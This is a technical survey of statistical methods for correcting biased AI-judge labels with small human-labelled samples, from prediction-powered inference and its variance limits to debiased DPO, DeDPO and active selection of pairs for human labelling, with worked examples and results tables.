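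Another way to correct the judge is to work backwards from its error rates. In the first case, it chose the new model on 84 per cent of the pairs where the person did and on 34 per cent of the others. If those rates hold in the large set, a 62 per cent result from the judge implies a human rate of 56 per cent. This is algebraically the same formula with a weight of about 2, four times the best value, which would make the 200 human labels only as informative as 66. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. That approach helps most when a developer already knows something about the judge's error rates from other work.

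### The limit of twice the data

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when human and AI labels are both yes-or-no and the pairs are chosen at random, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the correction with the best weight. The proof treats the judge as a black box and doesn't model how its errors depend on the prompt. Under these conditions, AI labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

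Their best-known result is that if the judge is right in at least half of cases, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the AI labels can at most double the effective number of human labels. This condition is meant to describe a new model that is better at a task than the model judging it.

A simple example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge marks 10 of the 100 answers wrongly. A judge that passed every answer would also make 10 mistakes. At best, the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong. That gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8.

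The win-rate example doesn't meet this condition, since the judge agrees with people on 75 or 90 per cent of pairs and the new model wins only 52 per cent. That is why 200 labels could be worth 558. Dorner and colleagues' doubling limit therefore doesn't apply to every comparison between models. But when two models are evenly matched and the judge has no overall lean, the correlation is $2g-1$, where $g$ is the judge's agreement with people, so the gain depends only on agreement:

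| Judge's agreement with people | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 110 |
| 75% | 133 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |
| 95% | 526 |

Most measured agreement rates for preferences are in the upper half of this table. The 85 per cent agreement between GPT-4 and experts in Zheng and colleagues' study gives a gain just short of doubling the data. When Dorner and colleagues used the labels from that study to estimate six models' win rates, the gain came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it.

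Disagreement among people also limits the gain, because no judge can predict which person will label a pair. In an evenly matched comparison with one human label per pair, a judge that knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer has $\rho^2 = 2c-1$, where $c$ is the share of pairs on which two random people agree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73 per cent, so even this ideal judge could make 100 of their labels only as useful as about 185 labels without a judge. Better AI judges will not raise this limit, though clearer questions to the human labellers might.

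High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose people prefer the new model's answer on 90 per cent of pairs, and a judge that reads nothing picks the new model at random 90 per cent of the time. The judge agrees with people on 82 per cent of pairs and has no bias, but its labels contain no information about which pairs the new model loses. There is no gain because the judge's labels have zero correlation with the human labels.

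Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using one model's answers in place of the answer key. The possible gain stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but it was still below two for the strongest models. The exceptions follow from the theory, in which the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it assesses. Tasks where checking is much easier than answering therefore allow larger savings.

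### From a win rate to a trained model

A preference-trained model depends on many quantities, and a win rate is only one. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference in features between two answers. How much people value length, for instance, becomes a coefficient that a developer can estimate from labelled pairs, with a margin of error.

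*PPI++* covers this case by correcting a loss instead of an average:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L^{\text{human}}_n(\theta) + \lambda\left(L^{\text{AI}}_N(\theta) - L^{\text{AI}}_n(\theta)\right)$$

The first term is the loss on the human labels. The bracketed term is the loss on the AI labels for the large set minus the loss on the AI labels for the double-labelled sample. As before, the judge's contribution cancels on average. Some training methods use losses of this kind.

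Dorner and colleagues proved the doubling limit for the average of a yes-or-no score, so it doesn't necessarily apply to reward models. It also covers only unbiased estimates, which developers rarely require. When developers shrink a reward model's coefficients towards zero, or assume that people's taste in essays resembles their taste in emails, they introduce some bias but reduce variance. The resulting model may match human preferences more closely than the limit suggests, but the remaining bias isn't guaranteed to be small.

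A small sample is also less useful when there are many things to correct. With 200 labels, a developer can estimate one average to within 7 points. Splitting them evenly among ten kinds of prompt leaves 20 labels for each and a margin of about 22 points, so the developer could detect only very large differences in the judge's bias between essays and code.

The correction also goes out of date as the policy changes. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example in which a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 15 more. If the models are scored by agreement with the judge, the weaker one gets 95 and the stronger one 85, the reverse of their true scores. Each improvement beyond the judge's ability counts as a mistake, so the judge's bias grows as the model improves, and a double-labelled sample of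 an old policy's answers can't correct for that growth.

### Dividing a human budget

Developers can also fine-tune the judge or the simulated people on human labels, which can improve the AI labels directly. But they can't then use the same human labels to measure the remaining bias, because a model tends to reproduce answers it was trained on and so looks more accurate than it is. They therefore have to divide their human labels between fine-tuning and measuring bias.

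Krsteski, Russo and colleagues studied this with real survey answers in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025). They simulated answers to three questions, about what people had eaten in a day, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Some simulations used demographic facts or a description of each person's past answers, and others used models fine-tuned on survey data. The researchers then corrected each simulation with 100 human answers. The table gives the range across the four simulation methods, each averaged over the three questions.

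| Estimate | Error as a share of the true average | Worth of 100 human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers only | 35–86% | no valid margin of error |
| Plain correction | 7–19% | 57–68 |
| Correction with the best weight | 3–5% | 101–107 |

The plain correction did worse than discarding the simulated answers. It is unbiased in theory, but the error in the table includes chance variation, and adding poorly correlated answers at full weight increases that variation. Choosing the weight prevented this, mostly by giving the simulated answers little weight, on average about 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 on the three questions. Nearly all of the fall in error, from 35 per cent or more to about 5 per cent, therefore came from the 100 people's answers. The simulated answers helped most on the food question, where adding them to 100 people's answers was as good as surveying 114 people.

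The formula predicts gains this small for simulated people. The answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated. At that correlation, even unlimited twins would make a sample of 100 people only as informative as a sample of 104.

Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers to the food question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when 20 per cent went to fine-tuning and 80 per cent to correction. Larger shares for fine-tuning gave a bigger gain in precision from the simulated answers, but also more error and more uncertainty. The researchers recommend keeping most of the human answers for correction.

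*Beyond the Mean* (2026), a later study of survey simulation, cites their results as evidence that prompting, fine-tuning and correction complement one another, but this is doubtful when estimating a single average. A developer with 1,000 human answers can average them directly. Using 200 for fine-tuning leaves 800, so the simulated answers would have to make those 800 as informative as 1,000, a gain of 25 per cent, to match the accuracy of the direct average. In the earlier test with 100 human answers, the fine-tuned simulations produced a gain of 3 per cent on this question. The researchers used at least a tenth of the human answers for fine-tuning in every split they tried, so the experiment can't show whether using none would have been better.

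Krsteski and colleagues' advice depends on the purpose. If the goal is a simulation that can answer further questions, they suggest fine-tuning on all the available answers. Preference training is closer to this case because it also produces a model, but a developer who holds back no labels cannot measure the remaining bias.

Correcting the average can also increase the error for some groups, because a single shift can't fix errors that differ between groups. Shifting all of the fine-tuned model's answers about food by the amount that corrected the overall average reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. The error fell for six of the seven groups examined.

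A budget may also have to cover two kinds of human judgement. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who can either give the true answer or, for less money, say which of two AI answers is closer to it. The paper shows that the comparisons can be worth buying if they give enough information for their cost, but that without a meaningful share of true answers the estimate doesn't converge to the truth, however much data there is. Suppose two models rate the politeness of a message at 4 and 5, when people would rate it at 2. A person will say that 4 is closer, but no number of such comparisons will reveal that the true rating is 2.

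### Human labels that are not a random sample

Public leaderboards, which rank models by users' votes, often depart from random sampling on purpose by showing some pairs of models more often than others, for example to separate close rivals or test a new model quickly. Suppose a model wins half of 900 comparisons with close rivals and 90 per cent of 100 comparisons with weaker models. Its raw win rate is 54 per cent, but it would be 70 per cent if both kinds of opponent counted equally.

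*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to this situation. The method divides each human vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models, so votes on rarely chosen pairs count for more. The theory also allows a separate weight on the AI labels for each pair, because an AI judge may be reliable on some pairs and not on others. The method works only if the platform knows these probabilities and none of them is close to zero.

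They tested it on ten models with 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the AI judge labelled. The platform mostly compared the models that were leading at the time. Under this policy, the intervals from *PPI++*, which assumes random sampling, never contained the true difference for at least one pair of models. The new method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true difference at least 88 per cent of the time for every pair. Its squared error was 36 per cent lower than with votes alone, which is equivalent to having 56 per cent more votes.

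However, a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family simulated the votes, choosing the answer it scored higher and recording a tie when the scores were close. It always gives the same result for the same pair of answers. Disagreement among real voters lowers the correlation that any judge can reach, so 56 per cent is probably too high for a real leaderboard.

Sargent and colleagues also prove that human votes can't be phased out without slowing the gain in precision when people's choices are partly unpredictable. If the probability of asking people about a pair of models shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate as total votes grow. The unpredictability matters because a judge that could reproduce every individual choice would remove the need for people. In a separate simulation, they used the judge to show users expensive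 models less often while keeping the same precision. This cut the cost of running the models by 53 per cent with a perfect judge, 14 per cent with a mediocre one and almost nothing with a useless one.

### Rare faults

A random sample is good at measuring common errors and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose an AI judge rewards dangerous advice on one kind of medical question, which makes up 0.5 per cent of prompts. The chance that 500 random human labels include no such prompt is

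$$(1 - 0.005)^{500} \approx 0.08$$

So about one sample in twelve misses the fault entirely. The others contain 2.7 affected prompts on average, but even they may not expose it. If the judge and the human labellers disagree on 25 per cent of pairs for ordinary reasons, the two or three affected pairs are mixed in with about 125 other disagreements. A developer who wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least ten affected prompts would need labels for about 3,100 randomly chosen prompts.

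Prediction-powered inference does not help with rare faults in the judge. A fault on 0.5 per cent of prompts changes a win rate by at most half a percentage point, while the margin of error with 500 human labels is over 4 points. The corrected average can be accurate even if the judge is wrong every time on the affected prompts. Training then makes the policy's answers to those prompts worse, because nothing in the reward corrects the fault. The prompts stay rare because users, not the policy, choose them, but the fault would still affect about 5,000 of every million conversations.

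Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to turn this problem into a general lower bound. In his set-up, feedback is unreliable on a share $\alpha$ of prompts, which he calls hard. He imagines two worlds that differ only in which answers are better on the hard prompts, and a learner that must work out which world it is in from at most $n$ rounds of feedback. $\gamma$ is the average loss from choosing the wrong world's answers, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the labels on hard prompts are from a coin toss. The result is

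$$\text{expected loss} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\,\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon \operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

The argument is that only labels on hard prompts help distinguish the two worlds. A random sample of $n$ labels includes about $n\alpha$ of these, and each contains little information when $\varepsilon$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expected loss after 500 labels is still at least 20 per cent of $\gamma$ in one of the two worlds.

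Gaikwad's assumptions aren't quite consistent. They let the better answer change between the two worlds, and also let the labels favour the better answer in one world and the worse answer in the other. Suppose the possible answers are A and B. In the first world, A is better and the labels favour it 60 per cent of the time. In the second, B is better but the labels still favour A 60 per cent of the time. The labels look the same in both worlds, so no number of them can show which world we are in. The true loss therefore doesn't shrink with $n$, and the formula is too optimistic.

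The formula does make sense if the labels favour the better answer in both worlds, but only weakly. It then describes noisy labels on rare prompts, which is what a developer has when using human labels to find an AI judge's rare faults. If the human labellers tend to prefer the worse answer on those prompts, more of their labels won't help, and the developer needs another way to tell which answer is better.

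Gaikwad's companion result is that an "oracle" that recognises hard prompts is enough to overcome the problem. This has the same flaw, since someone can know where labels are misleading without knowing which answer is better. The result is useful, however, when labels are noisy but not systematically misleading. If people choose the better answer 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 115 labels on hard prompts picks the wrong world less than 10 per cent of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, a developer labelling prompts at random would need about 23,000 human labels to get those 115. A developer who could recognise the hard prompts automatically would still have to screen about 23,000 prompts, but people would need to label only 115 of them.

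Gaikwad describes $n$ as a budget of queries that the learner can choose, but his proof treats it as the number of prompts drawn at random. The bound therefore doesn't limit a developer who can search a large pool of prompts and send only suspicious ones to people. Such a search needs some prior idea of what the fault looks like, and the theory doesn't cover how to get one.

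## Experiments that correct training with a small set of human labels

The easiest way to use a few human labels is to add them to the AI labels and train as usual. This does little to correct the AI labels' bias if they far outnumber the human ones. Suppose people prefer a plain answer to a padded one 60 per cent of the time, while an AI judge prefers it 40 per cent of the time. If 1,000 human labels are mixed with 9,000 AI labels for such pairs, only 42 per cent of the labels favour the plain answer, so training still rewards padding.

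Giving the human labels more weight moves the mixture closer to people's judgements. If each human label counts nine times, the mixture is evenly split. If each counts fifty times, the mixture favours the plain answer 57 per cent of the time, and the AI labels have only 15 per cent of the total weight. Weighting therefore reduces bias but adds noise, and it removes the bias completely only if the AI labels have no weight.

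### Mixing labels and training in stages

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adding AI labels to human labels didn't improve summaries. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the combination on image generators in *DeDPO*, with far fewer human labels. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs of images and scored its output with PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. With 1,250 human-labelled pairs alone, the score was 21.76. When they added 3,750 pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, it fell to 21.71.

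Adding many more AI labels didn't help. With the human-labelled pairs fixed at about 1,200, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. These differences are small, but they are larger than the variation across test runs with different random seeds, which was only about 0.01. For SDXL, a larger image generator, mixing 3,750 AI labels with the human ones raised the score slightly, from 22.57 to 22.61.

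Another simple method is to train on synthetic labels first and human labels second, so that the human labels have the last influence on the model. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a reward model trained roughly this way. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality pairs, labelled by a group of other reward models. The second stage used about 350,000 better pairs, with labels based partly on how strongly people preferred one answer, and adjusted the model much less at each step. Cohere moved pairs to the first stage if the models' labels contradicted the human ones. The reward model scored 92.7 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test, but this doesn't show how much the order of training contributed.

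Training on human labels before synthetic data looks less promising than training on them afterwards. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) describes an AI judge that learns from synthetic pairs over several rounds. Starting with a model fine-tuned on human-labelled data gave no clear improvement over using synthetic pairs throughout.

The first stage can also work without preference labels. *GRAM* (2025) first trains a reward model to write two answers to each prompt, then trains it on human preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trains the reward model to distinguish between different models' answers. Without that stage, the reward model was still competitive at predicting preferences, but the policies trained with it were substantially worse, so its accuracy alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

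### Extending a few human labels to many pairs

A developer can use human labels to build a better AI labeller instead of adding them to the training data. AI labellers can often be improved. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative Reward Models* that AI judges with no task-specific training did 9 to 36 per cent worse than Bradley–Terry reward models on the kind of data those reward models had learned from.

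In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) built a labeller from at most 500 labelled pairs. They ran each answer through a language model and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to separate the activations of preferred answers from those of rejected ones. The probe labelled up to 50,000 more pairs, and the researchers trained a policy on those labels.

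On Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue data, the probe matched the human label on 57 to 62 per cent of pairs, close to the 63 per cent on which people agree with one another. Models of up to 14 billion parameters did no better than chance on the same data when prompted as judges. Policies trained on the probe's labels beat policies trained directly on the same 500 human labels, as judged by another language model. However, the method doesn't correct the probe's own mistakes, and if all 500 human labels went into training the probe, none are left to measure those mistakes.

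The approach may suit groups whose preferences AI judges don't share. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped the PRISM data by people's age and location and found that, in models that had only been pre-trained, preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average activations. Most or all of that difference disappeared after fine-tuning and preference training. Standard preference training may therefore make a model worse at recognising what some people prefer.

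*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of labelled pairs to find a reward threshold that separates winning answers from losing ones. Other answers are then labelled by which side of the threshold they fall on. With 1 per cent of the UltraFeedback dataset, this method beat other methods trained on 10 per cent. Language models supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so the result does not show how well the method extends a small set of human labels.

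### Debiased DPO, term by term

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss itself. Their debiased DPO applies the idea of prediction-powered inference, using a small double-labelled sample to remove a judge's average error. With $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ double-labelled ones, the loss is

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi; a_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\Big[\ell(\pi; a_j) - \ell(\pi; h_j)\Big]$$

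Here $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss on one pair, $a$ is the AI label and $h$ is the human label. The first term is the loss a developer would minimise with AI labels alone. The second term estimates how much the AI labels distort that loss by computing it on each double-labelled pair, once with each label. The weights $w_j$ equal 1 if the same model wrote the answers in both sets.

When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. When they differ, it simplifies to $m$, the reward gap that the policy implies in favour of the person's choice:

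$$\ell(\pi; a) - \ell(\pi; h) = \log\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)} = m$$

So only the pairs where the judge and the person disagree affect the correction, and each one pushes the policy towards the person's choice.

In the padding example, let $m$ be the reward gap in favour of the plain answer. Training on the AI labels alone gives $\sigma(m) = 0.4$, an implied preference of 40 per cent for the plain answer. People choose that answer 20 percentage points more often than the judge does, so the correction subtracts $0.2m$ from the loss. The minimum is then where $\sigma(m) - 0.4 - 0.2 = 0$, so $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, which matches the human preference of 60 per cent.

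Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, the correction has a gradient with respect to $m$ that stays the same size however large $m$ becomes. A model that memorised the pairs on which the labels differ could therefore lower its loss indefinitely by widening the gaps on them. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming bounded rewards, but in practice a developer would need to watch for it, especially when training for a long time on a small human sample.

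### Answers written by different models

The weights matter when one model wrote the AI-labelled answers and another wrote the double-labelled ones, for example because the human labels come from an older project. Each weight compares how likely the two models were to write the pair:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI set}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human set}}(y_1 \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{AI set}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human set}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

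Suppose the older model pads 1 per cent of its answers and the newer one pads 5 per cent, and that answers differ only in padding. A double-labelled pair with one padded and one plain answer gets a weight of 5/1 × 95/99, or about 4.8, because such pairs are about 4.8 times as common in the newer model's output.

Real answers are long, so small differences in probability multiply. If each token of a 300-token answer is 1 per cent more likely under the newer model than under the older one, the whole answer is about 20 times as likely. A pair of such answers gets a weight of nearly 400, and a few pairs like this could dominate the correction. The weights also adjust only for differences in the answers. If people labelled mostly essays and the judge labelled mostly code, the correction would still reflect the judge's errors on essays.

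### The error bound

Xia and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the policy can represent the true reward, and that no relevant answer has a probability too close to zero. They then show that the average reward of the debiased policy falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat{w} - w\rVert\right)$$

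Here $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, $\nu$ is the disagreement rate, $\epsilon$ is the lower limit on the probabilities and weights, and $\hat{w} - w$ is the error in estimating the weights. The first term shrinks as AI labels are added, and the second as human labels are added. Reducing disagreement from 40 to 10 per cent halves the second term, as does collecting four times as many human labels. The last term is zero if the weights are known.

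A more accurate judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed, though disagreement can't fall to zero while people disagree with one another.

The bound also doesn't establish that the correction is better than training on the human labels alone. The comparable term for human labels alone is $\sqrt{v/n}$, which looks larger, but the bound omits constant factors, so the two terms can't be compared directly. If they could, a judge that tosses a coin, and so has a disagreement rate of 50 per cent, would reduce the error from limited human data by 29 per cent, even though its labels contain no information.

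### Correction without the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores fit that pattern. When people almost always choose the same answer, the fitted reward gap can also grow large enough to overwhelm the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Xia and colleagues therefore offer a second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), which doesn't use reward scores. It trains the policy to maximize how often people would prefer its answers to the reference model's, while keeping the drift penalty.

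At each step of training, the policy writes new answers and the AI judge compares them with the reference model's to estimate the policy's win rate. DIPO then estimates the judge's error from the double-labelled sample, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy and the reference model are likely to write, and subtracts that error from the win rate. The correction can therefore change as the policy changes. But if the policy develops a habit that appears nowhere in the double-labelled answers, reweighting those answers can't show how people would judge it.

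The remaining bias depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in estimating how likely the human-labelled answers were. If these errors were 20 and 10 per cent, their product would be 2 per cent. Xia and colleagues also prove that DIPO estimates the win rate as precisely as possible in large samples, but the proof requires the judge's error to shrink towards zero, which excludes a judge with a lasting bias. DIPO can still correct such a judge's bias if the answer probabilities are known, but the best precision is no longer guaranteed.

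### Results on text

To test debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in preference datasets at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the true labels on 20 per cent of the pairs. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture and with DPO on all the true labels. In a separate test, a weak model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels, and a stronger one, Qwen3-30B, supplied labels in place of human annotators. The two models agreed on 62 per cent of pairs.

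The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against existing answers for the other tasks. For the other tasks, the temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, was 0.1.

| Task and source of the label errors | Source of the true labels | Mixed DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
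| Summaries, random flips | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model's labels | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

No people judged the trained policies. A sentiment classifier scored the film reviews, GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries and the first dialogue test, and Qwen3-30B judged the last test, for which it had also supplied the true labels. Within each test, all the pairs came from the same source, so these experiments didn't test the weights for answers written by different models.

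Random flips are also an easier problem than bias, because they shrink the reward gap without reversing it. After the restoration, 32 per cent of the mixed labels were still wrong. If people chose an answer 90 per cent of the time, the mixed labels would favour it 64 per cent of the time, and the fitted reward gap would fall from 2.2 to 0.6. A smaller $\beta$ might recover part of the difference without correction for bias.

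The weak model's errors are closer to the problem developers face. In that test, debiased DPO closed about 60 per cent of the gap between mixed DPO and DPO on all true labels, compared with about 90 per cent in the two tests that flipped people's labels. The disagreement rates were nearly the same, at 38 and 40 per cent, so the type of error may explain the difference, although the judge and the pairs also differed between the tests.

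The results for DIPO were less clear. On summaries at the lower temperature, it won 71.7 per cent of comparisons, against 66.2 per cent for its uncorrected version trained on mixed labels. But Sampled IPO, an existing method with no correction for bias, won 73.1 per cent. In this test, Qwen3-1.7B provided the labels in place of human annotators and also judged the results, although Xia and colleagues had used it as the weak annotator in their other experiment.

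A version called DIPO+ gives the human labels extra weight by adding a second estimate of the win rate based only on them. This raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7 to 77.6 per cent, while training on all the true labels gave 85.3 per cent. On dialogue at the same temperature, the win rate rose only from 60.3 to 60.5 per cent. The extra estimate also makes the drift penalty relatively weaker, so the human labels may not account for all of the gain on summaries.

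### The missing comparison with human labels alone

None of the tests compared debiased DPO with a policy trained only on the restored human labels, which is the comparison a developer most needs. The theory of estimating averages suggests that such a policy might have done well. With 40 per cent of labels flipped and four AI-labelled pairs for every double-labelled one, 100 human labels used with the plain correction are only as informative as 54 used alone. Training a policy differs from estimating an average, so these numbers may not carry over. But debiased DPO may have come close to DPO on all the true labels because a fifth of those labels was nearly enough on its own.

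Disagreement this high is close to what researchers find between strong AI judges and ordinary users. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge matched 68 per cent of 155,577 votes by chatbot users. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 also matched 68 per cent, on a dataset of about 55,000 comparisons.

If the votes were evenly split and the judge had no overall lean, 100 human labels at that rate would be worth 78 with the plain correction and at most 115 with the best weight on the AI labels. Debiased DPO uses the plain correction, so a developer with such a judge should consider reducing the weight of the AI labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* instead trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, so that a developer can use the AI labels selectively.

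### The same correction for image models

Pham and colleagues did compare their method, DeDPO, with training on human labels alone. DeDPO uses almost the same loss as debiased DPO, but includes the double-labelled pairs in the first term and leaves out the weights for answers from different models. They show that using this loss amounts to changing the target label on each double-labelled pair. With a quarter of the pairs double-labelled, a pair that the judge labels 0 and a person labels 1 gets a target of 4, and a pair with the opposite labels gets a target of −3. These exaggerated targets make up for the judge's similar errors on pairs that people haven't labelled.

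The researchers used two datasets of human preferences, FiFA-5K and HPDv2, and three sources of AI labels. The first was self-training, which labelled each pair of images using the image generator's own implied reward gap between them. The other two were separate models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed with people on about 80 per cent of pairs, and CLIP on only about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The table gives PickScores.

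| Training labels | FiFA-5K, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FiFA-5K, SDXL | HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| The same, with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 CLIP, with DeDPO | 21.90 | 22.57 | 21.60 | 22.44 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 self-training, with DeDPO | 21.84 | 22.62 | 21.65 | 22.52 |
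| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

The best evidence for DeDPO comes from SDXL on FiFA-5K. Adding Qwen's labels with the correction raised the score by 0.26, almost as much as 3,750 more human labels did, while self-training added only 0.05 and CLIP's nearly random labels added nothing. The result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same dataset is harder to interpret because CLIP's labels helped almost as much as Qwen's, so the improvement can't have come mainly from information in the labels. It may have come from the exaggerated targets or from training on more images. On HPDv2, even 3,750 more human labels made little or no difference, so that dataset is a weak test of how well AI labels replace human ones.

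DeDPO prevented the damage from adding too many AI labels. With about 1,200 human-labelled pairs, its score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of AI-labelled pairs grew from about 3,000 to 98,000. But the extra AI labels barely improved the score, as the theory of estimating averages would predict.

Pham and colleagues also compared Qwen's errors with random ones, flipping 20 per cent of the labels to match Qwen's error rate. On FiFA-5K with Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO scored 21.91 with Qwen's labels and 21.72 with the flipped ones. Ordinary DPO scored 21.76 with human labels alone, so adding the flipped labels lowered the score even with DeDPO's correction. Ordinary DPO on mixed labels also did worse with the flips, scoring 21.49 against 21.71 with Qwen's labels. An experiment with random flips may therefore be a poor guide to how a method handles a real judge with the same error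 rate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 200 comparisons of these images, and no people assessed them. On general preference, SDXL trained with DeDPO won about 57 per cent of the comparisons and lost about 30 per cent against the version trained on four times as many human labels. This advantage is larger than the nearly equal PickScores suggest, and human judgments would be needed to determine which measure is closer to people's preferences.

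### Doubly robust alignment

The correction in DIPO resembles an earlier method that addresses a different problem. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) start with one set of human-labelled pairs. To estimate a policy's win rate, they use a preference model to predict how people would compare the policy's answers with those in the data, then correct its errors with the human labels. The correction depends on an estimate of the reference policy, the model that wrote the answers in the data. The method is called doubly robust because the win-rate estimate converges to the true value if either the preference model or the estimate of the reference policy is correct.

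Xu and colleagues show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, errors in the reward model directly limit ordinary reinforcement learning, and errors in the reference policy directly limit DPO. Their method is limited only by the product of the two errors. They tested this on film reviews, with labels from a sentiment classifier. When they either replaced the preference model with random numbers or used the wrong reference policy, the estimate still became accurate with more data, but when they did both, it remained poor and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs.

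They also trained policies on existing human labels and used GPT-4o to judge the results. On summaries, the method clearly beat both DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning. On dialogue, the version based on the Bradley–Terry model won 57 per cent of comparisons with reinforcement learning and did about as well as DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did best.

An AI judge could serve as the preference model in this method, with a few human labels correcting its errors. But the preference models in the summary and dialogue experiments were trained on human comparisons, so the results don't show how well the method would correct an AI judge trained without them.

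## Experiments that choose which pairs people should label

Most of the correction methods so far assume that people label pairs picked at random. If an AI judge agrees with people on 80 per cent of pairs, four out of five human labels only confirm the AI label. A developer who could guess where the judge was wrong could spend the same budget on pairs that need correcting.

### Where a human label is worth most

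The best rule for estimating an average is to sample most where the AI makes the largest errors. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) give the exact proportions in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. With yes-or-no verdicts, people should label each kind of pair at a rate proportional to the square root of its disagreement rate. If an AI judge disagrees with people on 40 per cent of poetry pairs and 10 per cent of code pairs, people should label poetry pairs at twice the rate of code pairs.

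When labels are used for training, it also matters how much an error affects the model. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using mathematics and logic problems, where a label is an answer rather than a preference. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the most common one becomes the label. Training on these labels alone improved the model at first, then made it much worse as training on wrong majority answers made those answers more common.

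Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result, and that result is used as the label. If the other three are also wrong, correcting the label gives all eight the same score, and this training method learns nothing from a group with identical scores. If the other three are right, correcting the label reverses the training signal for all eight. Wang and colleagues score an error by the distance between the signals from the wrong and right labels, which is 2.8 in the first case and 5.7 in the second. Correcting the highest-scoring errors helped most, while using the same labeling budget at random didn't prevent the collapse.

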